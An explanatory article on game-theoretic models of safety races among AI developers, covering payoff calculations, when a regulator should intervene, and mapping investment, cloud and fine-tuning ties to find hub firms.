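# How an outside body can raise safety compliance among unequally connected AI developers

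## The race model, the network and the outside body

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sell rival products, copy each other's methods, invest in each other and rent each other computing power. A few companies have many of these ties, while most have few. If those few influence many others, an outside body could raise safety compliance across the industry by changing how they behave, for less than it would cost to deal with every company separately. An outside body is an organisation that does not itself develop AI, such as a regulator or an international agency. Safety compliance means following safety precautions even though they cost money and slow development. Interference means anything the outside body does deliberately to change developers' earnings, options or behaviour, such as making a payment, imposing a fine, carrying out an inspection or securing a binding commitment.

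Tests and approvals take time, so a developer that skips them reaches the market sooner than rivals that keep testing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) simulated this race by pairing participants and having them choose repeatedly between safe development, which advanced them one step, and unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half. Participants chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so. They also chose it more often when they had fallen behind, though the statistical support for that effect is weaker. The researchers found both patterns in exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses.

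Most of the work on what an outside body could do about this pressure uses mathematical models. Much of it builds on the race model in *To regulate or not* by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), who said they turned to modelling because data were lacking. In *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) applied the same model to networks in which some developers have far more ties than others.

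### Firms that copy what pays

Both models use evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics for situations where the success of a behaviour depends on how many others behave the same way. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, traces it to a 1973 paper on animal contests by John Maynard Smith and George Price. A successful behaviour spreads in biology because its carriers leave more offspring, and among firms because other firms copy it. Each firm in the model compares its own earnings with a neighbour's and may switch to the neighbour's behaviour, without looking ahead or working out an optimal plan.

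At each step of the simulation the computer picks a developer A at random, then one of A's neighbours, B. If A earns $f_A$ and B earns $f_B$, A adopts B's behaviour with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta (f_A - f_B)}}$$

When the two earn the same, A switches half the time. The more B out-earns A, the closer the probability of switching comes to one. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply firms respond to a difference in earnings. At zero they switch at random, and at very high values they always follow the better earner.

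Cimpeanu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, which makes copying almost deterministic when earnings differ by tens of units, as they do in the example below. Fernández Domingos and Han found that a value of 0.01 best fit their participants' choices. The two values cannot be compared directly, because $\beta$ multiplies earnings and the two games have different payoff scales. Still, real people seem to follow payoffs much less closely than simulated firms do.

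### The race game

Two developers compete to finish a fixed number of development steps. Each earns income from intermediate products along the way, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. If they finish together, they split the prize.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the network simulations |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ | cost of precautions, per round | 1 |
| $b$ | market income the two developers compete for, per round | 4 |
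| $s$ | speed of an unsafe developer (a safe one has speed 1) | 1 to 5, often 1.5 |
| $B$ | final prize | 10,000 |
| $W$ | rounds a safe developer needs to finish | 100 or 1,000,000 |
| $p_{fo}$ | exposure probability | 0 to 1 |
| $p_r$ | disaster risk | 0 to 1 |

The exposure probability is the chance, in each round, that an unsafe developer is found out and customers reject its product. The developer then earns nothing in that round but stays in the race. The disaster risk is the chance that a developer that never takes precautions suffers a setback that wipes out all its gains, including the prize.

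Developers share each round's income in proportion to their speed. The row developer earns:

| In one round | against a safe rival | against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | $\frac{b}{2} - c$ | $(1-p_{fo})\frac{b}{s+1} + p_{fo}b - c$ |
| Unsafe | $(1-p_{fo})\frac{sb}{s+1}$ | $(1-p_{fo}^2)\frac{b}{2}$ |

A safe developer facing an unsafe one gets the small share $b/(s+1)$ if the rival escapes detection, and the whole market if the rival is caught. The bottom-right entry covers two unsafe developers. Each earns something only if it escapes detection, which happens with probability $1-p_{fo}$. It then splits the income with its rival if the rival also escapes, and takes all of it if the rival is caught. Its average income is $(1-p_{fo})[(1-p_{fo})\frac{b}{2} + p_{fo}b]$, which simplifies to the expression in the table.

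Cimpeanu and colleagues let each developer follow one of two fixed strategies for the whole race: always safe or always unsafe. Write $\pi_{SS}$, $\pi_{SU}$, $\pi_{US}$ and $\pi_{UU}$ for the four entries above, with the developer's own behaviour first and the rival's second. Adding the prize and the disaster risk gives the average payoff per round over a full race:

| Over the race, per round | against always safe | against always unsafe |
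|---|---|---|
| Always safe | $\frac{B}{2W} + \pi_{SS}$ | $\pi_{SU}$ |
| Always unsafe | $(1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W} + \pi_{US}\right)$ | $(1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{2W} + \pi_{UU}\right)$ |

Two safe developers finish together after $W$ rounds and split the prize. An unsafe developer needs only $W/s$ rounds, so against a safe rival it wins the whole prize $B$, or $sB/W$ per round. The factor $1-p_r$ in the bottom row is the chance that no disaster occurs.

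Developers' incentives then depend on how the prize, spread over the rounds, compares with ordinary income. In an early race, which Han and colleagues call the early regime, winning is nearly all that matters. With $W$ at 100, for example, the prize is worth 100 per round against an income of 4. In a late race, such as one with $W$ at a million, the prize is worth 0.01 per round, and developers care about the income they collect on the way.

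### An early race in numbers

Take an early race with $c=1$, $b=4$, $s=1.5$, $B=10{,}000$ and $W=100$, and set both the exposure probability and the disaster risk at one half. The table of race payoffs becomes:

| Payoff per round | against always safe | against always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 1.8 |
| Always unsafe | 75.6 | 38.25 |

If a developer's rival is safe, the developer earns 51 by staying safe and 75.6 by skipping precautions. If the rival is unsafe, the developer earns only 1.8 by staying safe, because the rival takes the prize, and 38.25 by skipping precautions. Whatever the rival does, a developer earns more by being unsafe, even with a one-in-two chance of losing everything. But if both are unsafe, each gets 38.25, when each could have had 51. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The conflict between private and collective interest depends on these numbers, and can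 disappear at other levels of disaster risk.

Exposure has little effect here. If inspectors caught every unsafe developer in every round, the 75.6 would fall only to 75, because an exposed developer loses the round's income but the prize is unaffected. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, which studies rewards and sanctions in the same race, drops exposure from the round payoffs on the grounds that the remaining parameters are enough to explain the results at its time-scale.

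The payoffs are averages per round, which affects the incentive to skip precautions. An unsafe winner finishes in about 67 rounds instead of 100, but over the whole race it can expect about 5,040, slightly less than the 5,100 that each of two safe developers collects. The temptation to skip precautions against a safe rival therefore comes entirely from the time saved. Averaging per round assumes that the developer could go straight on earning at the same rate elsewhere, which is a fair approximation for a company with further products lined up but a poor one for a contest that happens only once. Against an unsafe rival, skipping precautions gives a higher payoff whether it is averaged per round or totalled over the race.

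### Four patterns of ties

The race game described so far has two developers. The simulations have between 100 and about 1,000, and each plays the game with every developer it is tied to. Tied developers compete with each other, and each can observe and imitate the other. A developer's degree is its number of ties, and a hub is a developer whose degree is far higher than most others'.

Cimpeanu and colleagues compared four structures. In the well-mixed population, their reference case, each of 100 developers is connected to all the others. The square lattice is a 32 by 32 grid of developers that wraps around at the edges, so each has exactly four neighbours. It adds local structure but no inequality, since all positions on the grid are equivalent.

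The remaining two are scale-free networks of 1,000 developers, in which most have few ties and a few have very many. Developers average four ties, as on the lattice, but the share with $k$ ties falls roughly as $1/k^3$. Among well-connected developers, those with twice as many ties are therefore about eight times rarer.

Both kinds of scale-free network grow by adding one developer at a time. In the Barabási-Albert model, each newcomer forms ties with two existing developers and favours those that already have many ties, so early and lucky entrants become hubs. In the Dorogovtsev-Mendes-Samukhin model, the newcomer picks an existing tie at random and connects to the developers at both ends. This also favours hubs, because they have many ties, but it closes a triangle every time. The network is therefore highly clustered, meaning that two developers tied to the same third one are often tied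 to each other. Comparing the two models shows whether clustering has an effect beyond that of unequal numbers of ties.

Cimpeanu and colleagues add up a developer's payoffs over all its ties, so inequality in connections affects who imitates whom. With the payoffs of the early-race example, a safe hub with nine safe neighbours and one unsafe neighbour earns 9 × 51 + 1.8, or 460.8 per round. If the unsafe neighbour has just two ties, both to safe developers, it earns 151.2. The unsafe firm earns far more than the hub on the tie between them, but imitation depends on total payoffs, so it will almost certainly copy the hub. An unsafe hub would earn even more in the same position, so the advantage of being a hub does not by itself favour safety. When the researchers instead divided each developer's total by its number of ties, as if every tie were costly to maintain, the networks behaved much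 like the well-mixed case.

Each simulation starts with safe and unsafe strategies assigned to developers at random. On the scale-free networks, it runs for 10,000 generations. Each generation has as many copying opportunities as there are developers. Cimpeanu and colleagues generated ten networks of each scale-free type, ran the simulation 25 times on each, and averaged the share of unsafe developers near the end.

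### What the idealisation omits

All developers in this model face the same costs, income and speeds. A hub differs from a small firm only in its number of ties, but a real hub usually also has more money, more computing power and better lawyers. The ties never change. The model also has a thousand developers, far more than the number of firms at the frontier. With so few firms, the decisions of one or two can determine the outcome, and averages over many runs are less informative.

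Real developers also react to one another. Han and colleagues included a conditional strategy in their original model, in which a developer plays safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. Cimpeanu and colleagues left it out to isolate the effect of the network. They expected that restoring it would change little in an early race and more in a late one. The participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's study responded strongly to their opponents, so this is probably the omission that most needs fixing.

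In the basic model, a disaster harms only the developer who caused it. In a supplement, Han and colleagues let it destroy part or all of a safe rival's earnings too, and found little difference in the early race, because a safe developer that is losing to an unsafe one has almost nothing to lose. In the worked example, it earns 1.8 per round, which fully shared disasters would cut to 0.9. The model's larger omission is harm to the public, since it measures welfare as the developers' average payoff. A body charged with protecting the public would want precautions in some cases where skipping them raises welfare in the model.

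The model also simplifies by having firms race two at a time. Han and colleagues worked out a version with more teams in each race. Unsafe behaviour takes hold under a wider range of conditions in that version, because a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe team that wins. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the experimental version of the race to more than two companies.

Han and colleagues concede that unsafe conduct might lengthen the race, for instance if a scandal made people distrust the technology, and that a distant goal such as human-level AI may require the results of several races. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, object more broadly to the winner-takes-all picture. Open and proprietary AI models coexist, with different prices and uses. Laboratories sometimes cooperate, for example on shared safety tests.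 Customers decide whether to trust a product, and their decisions in turn affect what developers do. The race game is still useful for showing which way a change in payoffs or ties pushes behaviour, and under what assumptions, but its numbers don't forecast what any real company would earn.

### What the outside body can change

An outside body could act on nearly every part of this model, and the research considers a range of instruments:

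- It can bind selected firms to safe behaviour whatever that earns them. Modelling papers call such a committed firm a "zealot".
- It can give committed firms extra money or speed, so that their neighbours see them prosper and copy them.
- It can pay developers that comply. The amount added to one complying developer's payoff in one round is the endowment, written $\theta$.
- A fine lowers what an unsafe developer earns, and a related sanction slows its development.
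- Inspections raise the exposure probability.
- Under a voluntary agreement, which Han presents as a way to avoid over-regulation, firms choose whether to pledge safe conduct, and sanctions fall only on those that pledge and then break their word.
- The body can alter who has ties to whom, or what developers learn about one another.
- It can set requirements at a point in the supply chain on which many developers depend, such as a provider of chips or cloud computing, and have that supplier demand precautions from its customers.

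## Deciding whether to interfere, and in which direction

Before choosing among these instruments, an outside body has to work out whether developers need outside pressure. In the race model, they sometimes take precautions without it, and sometimes take more precautions than is good for them as a group. In *To regulate or not*, Han and colleagues used two tests to look for the conditions under which outside pressure would help in the well-mixed population.

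One test compares two uniform industries. Write $\Pi$ for the payoffs per round over a whole race, with the same subscripts as before. Safety is collectively better if developers earn more when all of them are safe than when all of them are unsafe:

$$\Pi_{SS} > \Pi_{UU}$$

The other test concerns which behaviour spreads when developers copy higher earners. Suppose one developer turns safe in an industry where everyone else is unsafe, and then suppose the reverse. If the lone safe developer is more likely to end up converting everyone than the lone unsafe one, safety is risk-dominant. In a large population that happens when

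$$\Pi_{SS} + \Pi_{SU} > \Pi_{US} + \Pi_{UU}$$

Each side is twice a developer's average earnings when half its rivals are safe, so the risk-dominant behaviour is the one that earns more in an evenly split industry. Developers in the analysis occasionally try something else at random, so the industry can spend time in either state, but it spends more in the one that risk dominance favours.

The body can stay out when the two tests agree, because developers then drift towards what is best for them collectively. If the tests disagree, the industry is in the dilemma region.

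### Early races

In an early race the prize swamps ordinary income, so the income terms can be left out. Two safe developers then earn $B/2W$ each and two unsafe ones earn $(1-p_r)sB/2W$. Safety is collectively better when $1 > (1-p_r)s$, or

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

For risk dominance, a safe developer earns $B/2W$ against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer earns $(1-p_r)sB/W$ against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. The inequality becomes $1 > 3s(1-p_r)$, or

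$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}$$

The dilemma region lies between these two values. If skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast, it runs from a disaster risk of 0.33 to one of 0.78. The early race of the previous section, with its income terms put back, gives these payoffs per round:

| Disaster risk | Everyone safe | Everyone unsafe | Behaviour that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
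| 0.1 | 51 | 68.9 | unsafe |
| 0.5 | 51 | 38.3 | unsafe |
| 0.9 | 51 | 7.7 | safe |

At a risk of 0.1, developers skip precautions and are better off for it. Forcing them to comply in this range, which Han and colleagues call the innovation zone, would cost each developer about a quarter of its earnings. At 0.5, getting everyone to comply would raise earnings by a third. At 0.9, in the compliance zone, precautions pay for themselves, so a rule adds little, although encouragement might lead developers to adopt precautions sooner while they are still experimenting.

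The pressure to cut corners also varies within the dilemma region. Up to a disaster risk of about two-thirds, a developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does. Above that, a developer earns more by being safe if its rival is safe, but too few rivals are. At a risk of 0.7, safe developers start to out-earn unsafe ones once about 79% of the industry is safe, while at 0.9 the threshold is only 14%. A body that got the industry past the threshold could, in principle, stop intervening.

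The lower boundary depends heavily on averaging payoffs per round, which rewards unsafe developers for the time they save. Over the whole race, each safe developer collects 5,100, while each unsafe one can expect $(1-p_r) \times 5{,}100$. Measured by these totals, any disaster risk above zero makes safety collectively better, and the innovation zone disappears. The case for leaving a low-risk early race alone therefore depends on how much finishing sooner is worth to the developers or the public.

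### Late races

When the prize is remote, developers live on their market income, and it matters how often customers reject unsafe products. Dropping the prize from the first test gives

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{b-2c}{b\,(1-p_{fo}^2)}$$

With a market income of 4, precautions costing 1 and an exposure probability of 0.6, safety is collectively better above a disaster risk of about 0.22. Below that value developers can be too cautious. At a risk of 0.1 their payoffs per round are:

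| | against always safe | against always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1.01 | 2.04 |
| Always unsafe | 0.88 | 1.16 |

Developers earn more by being safe, whether their rival is safe or unsafe, so safety spreads. But two safe developers earn 1.01 each, while two unsafe ones would earn 1.16 each. This reverses the prisoner's dilemma of the early race. When one developer in a pair is safe, the two together already collect all the market income. The second developer's precautions cost it 1 per round and mostly protect its own sales from its rival.

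Forcing safety on such an industry lowers welfare as defined in the model. If one developer in five skips precautions, average earnings are about 1.16. A rule that made the remaining fifth comply would reduce them to 1.01.

Putting the late-race payoffs into the risk-dominance test gives the second boundary, above which safety spreads:

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{\pi_{SS}+\pi_{SU}}{\pi_{US}+\pi_{UU}}$$

Both boundaries move with the exposure probability. For an unsafe speed of 1.5 they are:

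| Exposure probability | Safety is collectively better above a disaster risk of | Safety spreads above a disaster risk of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

When the probability of exposure is zero, developers are too reckless at disaster risks between 0.50 and 0.64, as in an early race. When it is 0.3, they are instead too cautious at disaster risks between 0.34 and 0.45. When it is 0.8, they are neither too reckless nor too cautious at any disaster risk.

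Han and colleagues describe the late dilemma as one of excess caution, even where exposure is rare, and conclude that less monitoring would raise welfare throughout it. At low exposure, this conclusion depends on how their version treats conditional developers, which copy a rival's last move. Such a developer skips precautions from the second round onwards when its rival is unsafe, yet their payoff table assigns it no disaster risk. If the table included that risk, conditional safety would beat unsafe behaviour under exactly the conditions that make safety collectively better, and there would be no excess caution at low exposure. The argument for relaxing inspections is stronger where exposure is moderate and disasters are unlikely.

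### The case against regulating early, and the reply

In these models, then, a body can do damage by demanding precautions. Han describes simulations in which sanctions fell on every risk-taker, slowing both the sanctioned developer and the one that imposed the sanction. Beneficial innovation suffered whenever the gain from speed outweighed the risk. *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article he wrote with two co-authors for The Conversation, accepts that reluctance to regulate may be justified, because regulation could stifle innovation and reduce the benefits of AI. Han also points out that the data needed to estimate risk are usually missing while a technology is young. A body that doesn't know which kind of race it is looking at might do best to wait.

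But waiting is also risky, because in an early race a developer may win before the data arrive. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) themselves concluded that the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate, and that a single rule for all races would work badly.

Failing to act can also reduce earnings more than promoting safety unnecessarily. In the early race above, unnecessary safety lowers each developer's earnings by at most 25.5 per round, a third of what it would otherwise earn. Failing to act loses up to about 33 out of 51, when the disaster risk is near the top of the dilemma region. The body does not need to know this risk exactly. An unsafe industry's earnings fall in a straight line as the risk rises, so an average estimate is enough as long as unsafe behaviour would otherwise prevail. Suppose the body thinks risks of 0.1 and 0.7 are equally likely. An unsafe industry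 would then earn 45.9 on average, against 51 for a safe one, so the body should promote safety even though there is an even chance that doing so is a mistake.

Mistaking a late race for an early one seems to do even less harm. In the late example, forcing safety causes a loss of about 0.15 per round, or 13%. That would add up over a million rounds, but in a race that long the body would have plenty of time to notice its mistake and lift the rule.

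*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator and a firm that learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Scaling up is irreversible, so holding back delays the gains if the technology turns out well but keeps open the option of halting if it turns out badly. The paper proposes a cap on how fast the firm may scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in, and proves that this cap gives the best worst-case result whatever the firm privately knows. The proof assumes that the regulator can see how far the firm has scaled up and can enforce the cap absolutely, which is a lot to expect of any body supervising AI developers.

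*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the view that regulation means falling behind, cites a 1995 argument from environmental policy that well-designed rules can prompt innovations whose savings offset part of the cost of compliance or exceed it. In the race model, such savings would lower the cost of precautions, $c$, and perhaps narrow the speed gap. But the argument comes from pollution control, and an outside body could not count on the same happening in AI.

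### Harm to people outside the race

All of these boundaries leave out harm to the public, which an outside body may exist to prevent. Competition already encourages risk-taking, and *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites a long-standing literature in which costs that fall on others encourage even more of it.

Adding those costs to the model is straightforward. Suppose a disaster costs outsiders $k$ times what it costs the developer that caused it. In the early race, the value of an unsafe industry falls from a share $1-p_r$ of its disaster-free earnings to a share $1-p_r-kp_r$, and safety becomes collectively better when

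$$p_r > \frac{1-1/s}{1+k}$$

With an unsafe speed of 1.5, the lower boundary falls from 0.33 to 0.17 if outsiders lose as much as the developer, and to 0.03 if they lose nine times as much. The upper boundary stays at 0.78 because harm to outsiders doesn't change a developer's earnings, and so doesn't affect which behaviour it copies. The dilemma region therefore expands downwards to cover most of the innovation zone.

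The late-race boundary shrinks by the same factor of $1+k$. At a disaster risk of 0.1, developers looked too cautious, but they no longer do once outsiders lose about 1.2 times what the developer loses. With an exposure probability of 0.6, the body would then have no reason to discourage precautions and no need to require them, since they spread anyway.

For a technology whose failures could hurt many people, $k$ might be far larger than one, and a body that used the original boundaries would too often decide not to interfere. But the model also omits customers who gain from earlier products, and counting them as well could raise the boundary again where disasters are mild and the products are valuable.

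Harm that spreads among the developers themselves has a different effect. Han and colleagues found that in a late race, sharing the harm doesn't move the collective boundary but makes individual developers more willing to take risks, because being safe no longer protects them. Their excess caution shrinks and eventually disappears.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the extreme case of shared harm, in which a catastrophe at any one laboratory wipes out what every laboratory has at stake. Each laboratory gets the full benefit of going faster but counts only its own share of the danger it adds. In his main scenario, three competing laboratories get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen for the laboratories' joint benefit would extend that stretch to 69 months and cut the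 chance to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. In this model, the laboratories would gain from a binding limit even without counting losses outside the industry.

In Gan's model, delay reduces danger only if safety research advances enough during the extra months. If knowledge does not improve while a hazardous system stays in use, going slower just prolongs exposure to it.

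### What the body has to estimate

To tell which of these regions a real race falls in, the body must estimate the time scale, the disaster risk and the speed gained by skipping precautions. Developers know the most about all three. But *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that the scientists and companies best placed to learn about a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, which gives them little reason to report their beliefs truthfully. The body therefore has to watch for signs that its estimates are wrong.

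To judge the time scale of the race, the outside body should compare the prize per round with ordinary market income. If it mistakes an early race for a late one, it will rely on exposing unsafe developers, who will lose customers but carry on because they can still win the prize. If it mistakes a late race for an early one, it will impose rules on developers most of whom were already careful. This will raise costs and slow down the remaining fast developers, with little improvement in safety.

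The disaster risk is the hardest estimate to check, because it applies to a whole race and may be observable only once. If the body's estimate is too low, developers that skip precautions will suffer serious setbacks more often than it expected, and if it is too high, they will keep finishing without mishap. A clean record among compliant developers is no evidence either way, since effective precautions would produce one whether the risk is high or low. The body therefore has to look at near misses, deliberate tests and developers beyond its reach.

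An error in estimating the speed gain shifts both boundaries of the early-race dilemma region. The region runs from a disaster risk of 0.33 to 0.78 at an unsafe speed of 1.5, and from 0.50 to 0.83 at a speed of 2. If the risk is 0.8, a body that believes the speed is 1.5 will expect developers to comply unaided, but they will abandon precautions if the speed is actually 2. If the risk is 0.4, a body that believes the speed is 2 when it is actually 1.5 will leave the industry alone, although binding developers to the precautions would have made them better off. The body can check its estimate by using release dates to compare how long similar products take with and without the precautions.

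## Mapping the ties between AI developers

Once an outside body has decided to promote safety, it needs to know which developers influence which others. The ties in the race model represent only competition and copying, but real firms also invest in one another, supply one another with chips or cloud computing, and build products on one another's models. A firm with many ties of one kind may have few of another, so the body has to choose a kind of tie before it can look for hubs.

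### What the race model's ties leave out

The model treats competing and copying as one relation, although a developer can copy a safety test from a laboratory it doesn't compete with for customers. The model also assumes that ties are mutual and equally strong, whereas investment, supply and model-building run in one direction, and some of these ties are far larger than others.

Investment would change the payoffs, because an investor shares in the other firm's earnings. In the early-race example, with a disaster risk of one half, a developer facing a safe rival gains 24.6 per round by skipping precautions (75.6 instead of 51). If the developer also owns 27% of that rival, the gain falls to 11.3, because beating the rival reduces the earnings it shares in. At a stake of one half, the gain would disappear. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, according to Világgazdaság's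 *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026). Such a stake wouldn't discourage the investor from racing against other firms.

A supplier can refuse to serve a customer that skips precautions, but no developer in the model has that power over another. The model also leaves out cases where one firm builds on another's AI system.

In the model, safety spreads through copying, which is the hardest relation to observe. The best evidence on how practices might spread comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff study of three partnerships between cloud companies and AI laboratories. The study found that such agreements give the cloud companies access to intellectual property and performance data, and may allow partners to place engineers in each other's companies. Safety practices could spread through these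 channels, but so could ways of saving time on testing.

### Investment and cloud contracts

According to the FTC staff, by January 2025 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud services and at least $3 billion on Google's, and OpenAI had committed to spend "billions" on Microsoft's. All three cloud companies develop their own AI models, so each invests in and supplies a laboratory that it may also compete with.

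In April 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips. That averages at least 15 per company, though several deals may involve the same partner.

An October 2026 bulletin by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, covers a wider group of 1,246 AI firms, including chipmakers and cloud companies. It identifies 972 investment relationships among them between 2021 and 2025. If each relationship joins a different pair, the average firm has about 1.6 investment ties, compared with four in the simulated networks. Joining 1,246 firms into one network takes at least 1,245 ties, so 972 ties leave at least 274 separate groups. In the simulated scale-free networks, a practice that starts at a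 hub has a path to every other developer, but these investment ties alone would not connect it to every firm.

Hindustan Times' *The interlinked AI business empire and its economics* reports that, in the same study, about 16% of investment deals between AI firms involved a supplier and its customer, but these deals made up 46.4% of the total value. In 73% of such relationships, the investor supplied computing power or infrastructure, according to Boursorama's *L'IA se finance à 55% en circuit fermé*. A body that mapped only the largest investments would therefore also find a good part of the supply network. The 46.4% is a loose measure because the economists counted the whole funding round whenever one investor in it also traded with the recipient.

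### Models built on other models

Developers of open models publish the numerical weights that determine how a model behaves, so others can fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes). Many of those who do this name the model they started from on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which makes fine-tuning the best-documented kind of tie.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the platform and found families of very unequal size. One base model from IBM had 18 direct derivatives. Across the platform, they counted about 191,000 fine-tuning links and nearly 120 million pairs of models with the same parent. The average fine-tuned model therefore shares its parent with about 1,250 others, so a few parents must have thousands of derivatives each.

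These links connect models, so a map of developers would have to merge each firm's models. It would also miss every derivative whose maker did not record the parent. A firm does not necessarily set an example of good conduct just because many developers build on its models. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives' documentation was about half as long as their parents'. About 15% of derivatives carried a different licence from their parent, often a more permissive one, even where that might breach the original terms.

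The hub in this network has changed within two years. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and the new models built on them. The share of new models built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The share built on Meta's models peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

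Measures of use can point to a different firm. On OpenRouter, a service through which customers run models, DeepSeek had the largest share of open-model traffic in January 2026, at 31%. Counting the models each organisation has released is even less helpful, because an organisation can release many models that nobody builds on. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025), the most prolific organisation accounts for about 17% of models.

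### A worked map of eight firms

A small map of the ties between Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba shows how to find a hub and how easily the result changes. It includes only ties that the FTC staff or later reporting describes. Világgazdaság covers Microsoft's newer contracts, Amazon's deal with OpenAI and Nvidia's investment in Anthropic. *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia* (Baker, 2026) covers Amazon's and Google's 2026 investments in Anthropic. Nvidia's stake in OpenAI comes from Liu and Mishra's *Who’s paying whom?*, and its stake in Meta from The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s web of AI bets*.

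| Pair | Investment | Cloud contract |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75bn | $250bn |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | up to $5bn | $30bn |
| Amazon and OpenAI | up to $50bn | $138bn |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $13bn | at least $4bn |
| Google and Anthropic | $12.55bn | at least $3bn |
| Nvidia and OpenAI | $30bn | |
| Nvidia and Anthropic | up to $10bn | |
| Nvidia and Meta | $3bn | |

A firm's degree is the number of rows in which it appears, counting only rows with an entry for the kind of tie in question:

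| Firm | Investment ties | As investor | As recipient | Cloud ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Nvidia | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Amazon | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Google | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic has the most ties of both kinds. But if the body wants a firm that might put pressure on others, it should look at investors, and Nvidia has stakes in the most firms. OpenAI has been paid or promised the most money, about $94 billion against $41 billion for Anthropic. It would still be ahead without the $35 billion from Amazon that is conditional. These totals are rough because they mix completed investments with promises.

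The choice of firms also affects which one counts as the hub. The Straits Times reports that Nvidia has stakes in xAI and the French developer Mistral too. Adding them to the map would give Nvidia five investment ties, the most of any firm.

Alibaba has no ties in either table, yet other developers build on its models more often than on any other company's. Most of those developers are not on this map.

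Clustering takes one more step. If a firm has $k$ ties, its neighbours form $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. If $e$ of those pairs have a tie of their own, the firm's clustering is

$$C = \frac{2e}{k(k-1)}$$

Anthropic's four investors form six pairs, and the map shows no investment within any pair, so Anthropic's clustering is 0. The same is true of every firm on the investment map with two or more ties, because all the money flows from one group of firms to another. Adding a competition tie between each pair of the three big cloud companies, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, connects three of Anthropic's six pairs and raises its clustering to 0.5. Microsoft and Amazon also gain two ties each, which brings them to four, the same number as Anthropic.

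Competition is the relation between developers closest to the race model, but it might produce no hubs. All eight firms develop AI models, and if each competes with all the others, every firm has seven ties and a clustering of 1, as in the well-mixed population. That probably overstates how much they compete, since a company selling to businesses and one giving away open models may have few customers in common. Still, an outside body can't assume that the firm with the most investors or cloud contracts also has the most competitors. If the leading developers all compete with one another, any advantage from targeting hubs would have to come from differences in whom they copy or depend on.

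### How far the simulated networks resemble the real one

Whether the simulations have the right number of firms depends on who counts as a developer. *The geography of AI firms* (2026), the BIS working paper, covers 1,246 firms in 32 economies and five layers of the supply chain: computing hardware, cloud infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. This is close to the 1,000 developers in the simulated scale-free networks, but many of these firms make chips or applications and do not train models. Only a small fraction are competing to build the most capable systems.

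A hub among so few firms has fewer ties relative to the average, but it connects directly to a larger share of the network. In a Barabási-Albert network of 1,000 developers, the largest hub usually has more than 50 ties, over twelve times the average, but is directly tied to only about one developer in twenty. On the eight-firm map, Anthropic has just twice the average number of investment ties, but is tied to four of the other seven firms. Its position also depends on a few contracts, and losing two would put it behind OpenAI and Nvidia.

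No published study appears to have established that the network of AI developers is scale-free. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite evidence that firms in technology networks differ widely in their number of connections, and then assume a scale-free structure. A network can have hubs without being scale-free. Testing for a scale-free structure requires data over a wide range of connections per firm, but on a map of eight firms that number can only run from zero to seven.

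The nearest evidence concerns other networks. *Bow-tie structure and community identification of global supply chain network* (2020) examines firms in general and finds that the number with $k$ links falls roughly as $1/k^{2.4}$ for incoming links and $1/k^{2.1}$ for outgoing ones. Firms with twice as many links are therefore about four or five times rarer, compared with eight times in the simulated networks. If AI developers followed the same pattern, their ties would be even more unequal than the simulations assume. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) maps the software behind language models and finds that one package has more than 2,200 links, while 38% of packages have only one. Many developers may therefore depend on the same software, but this is little evidence of how they influence each other.

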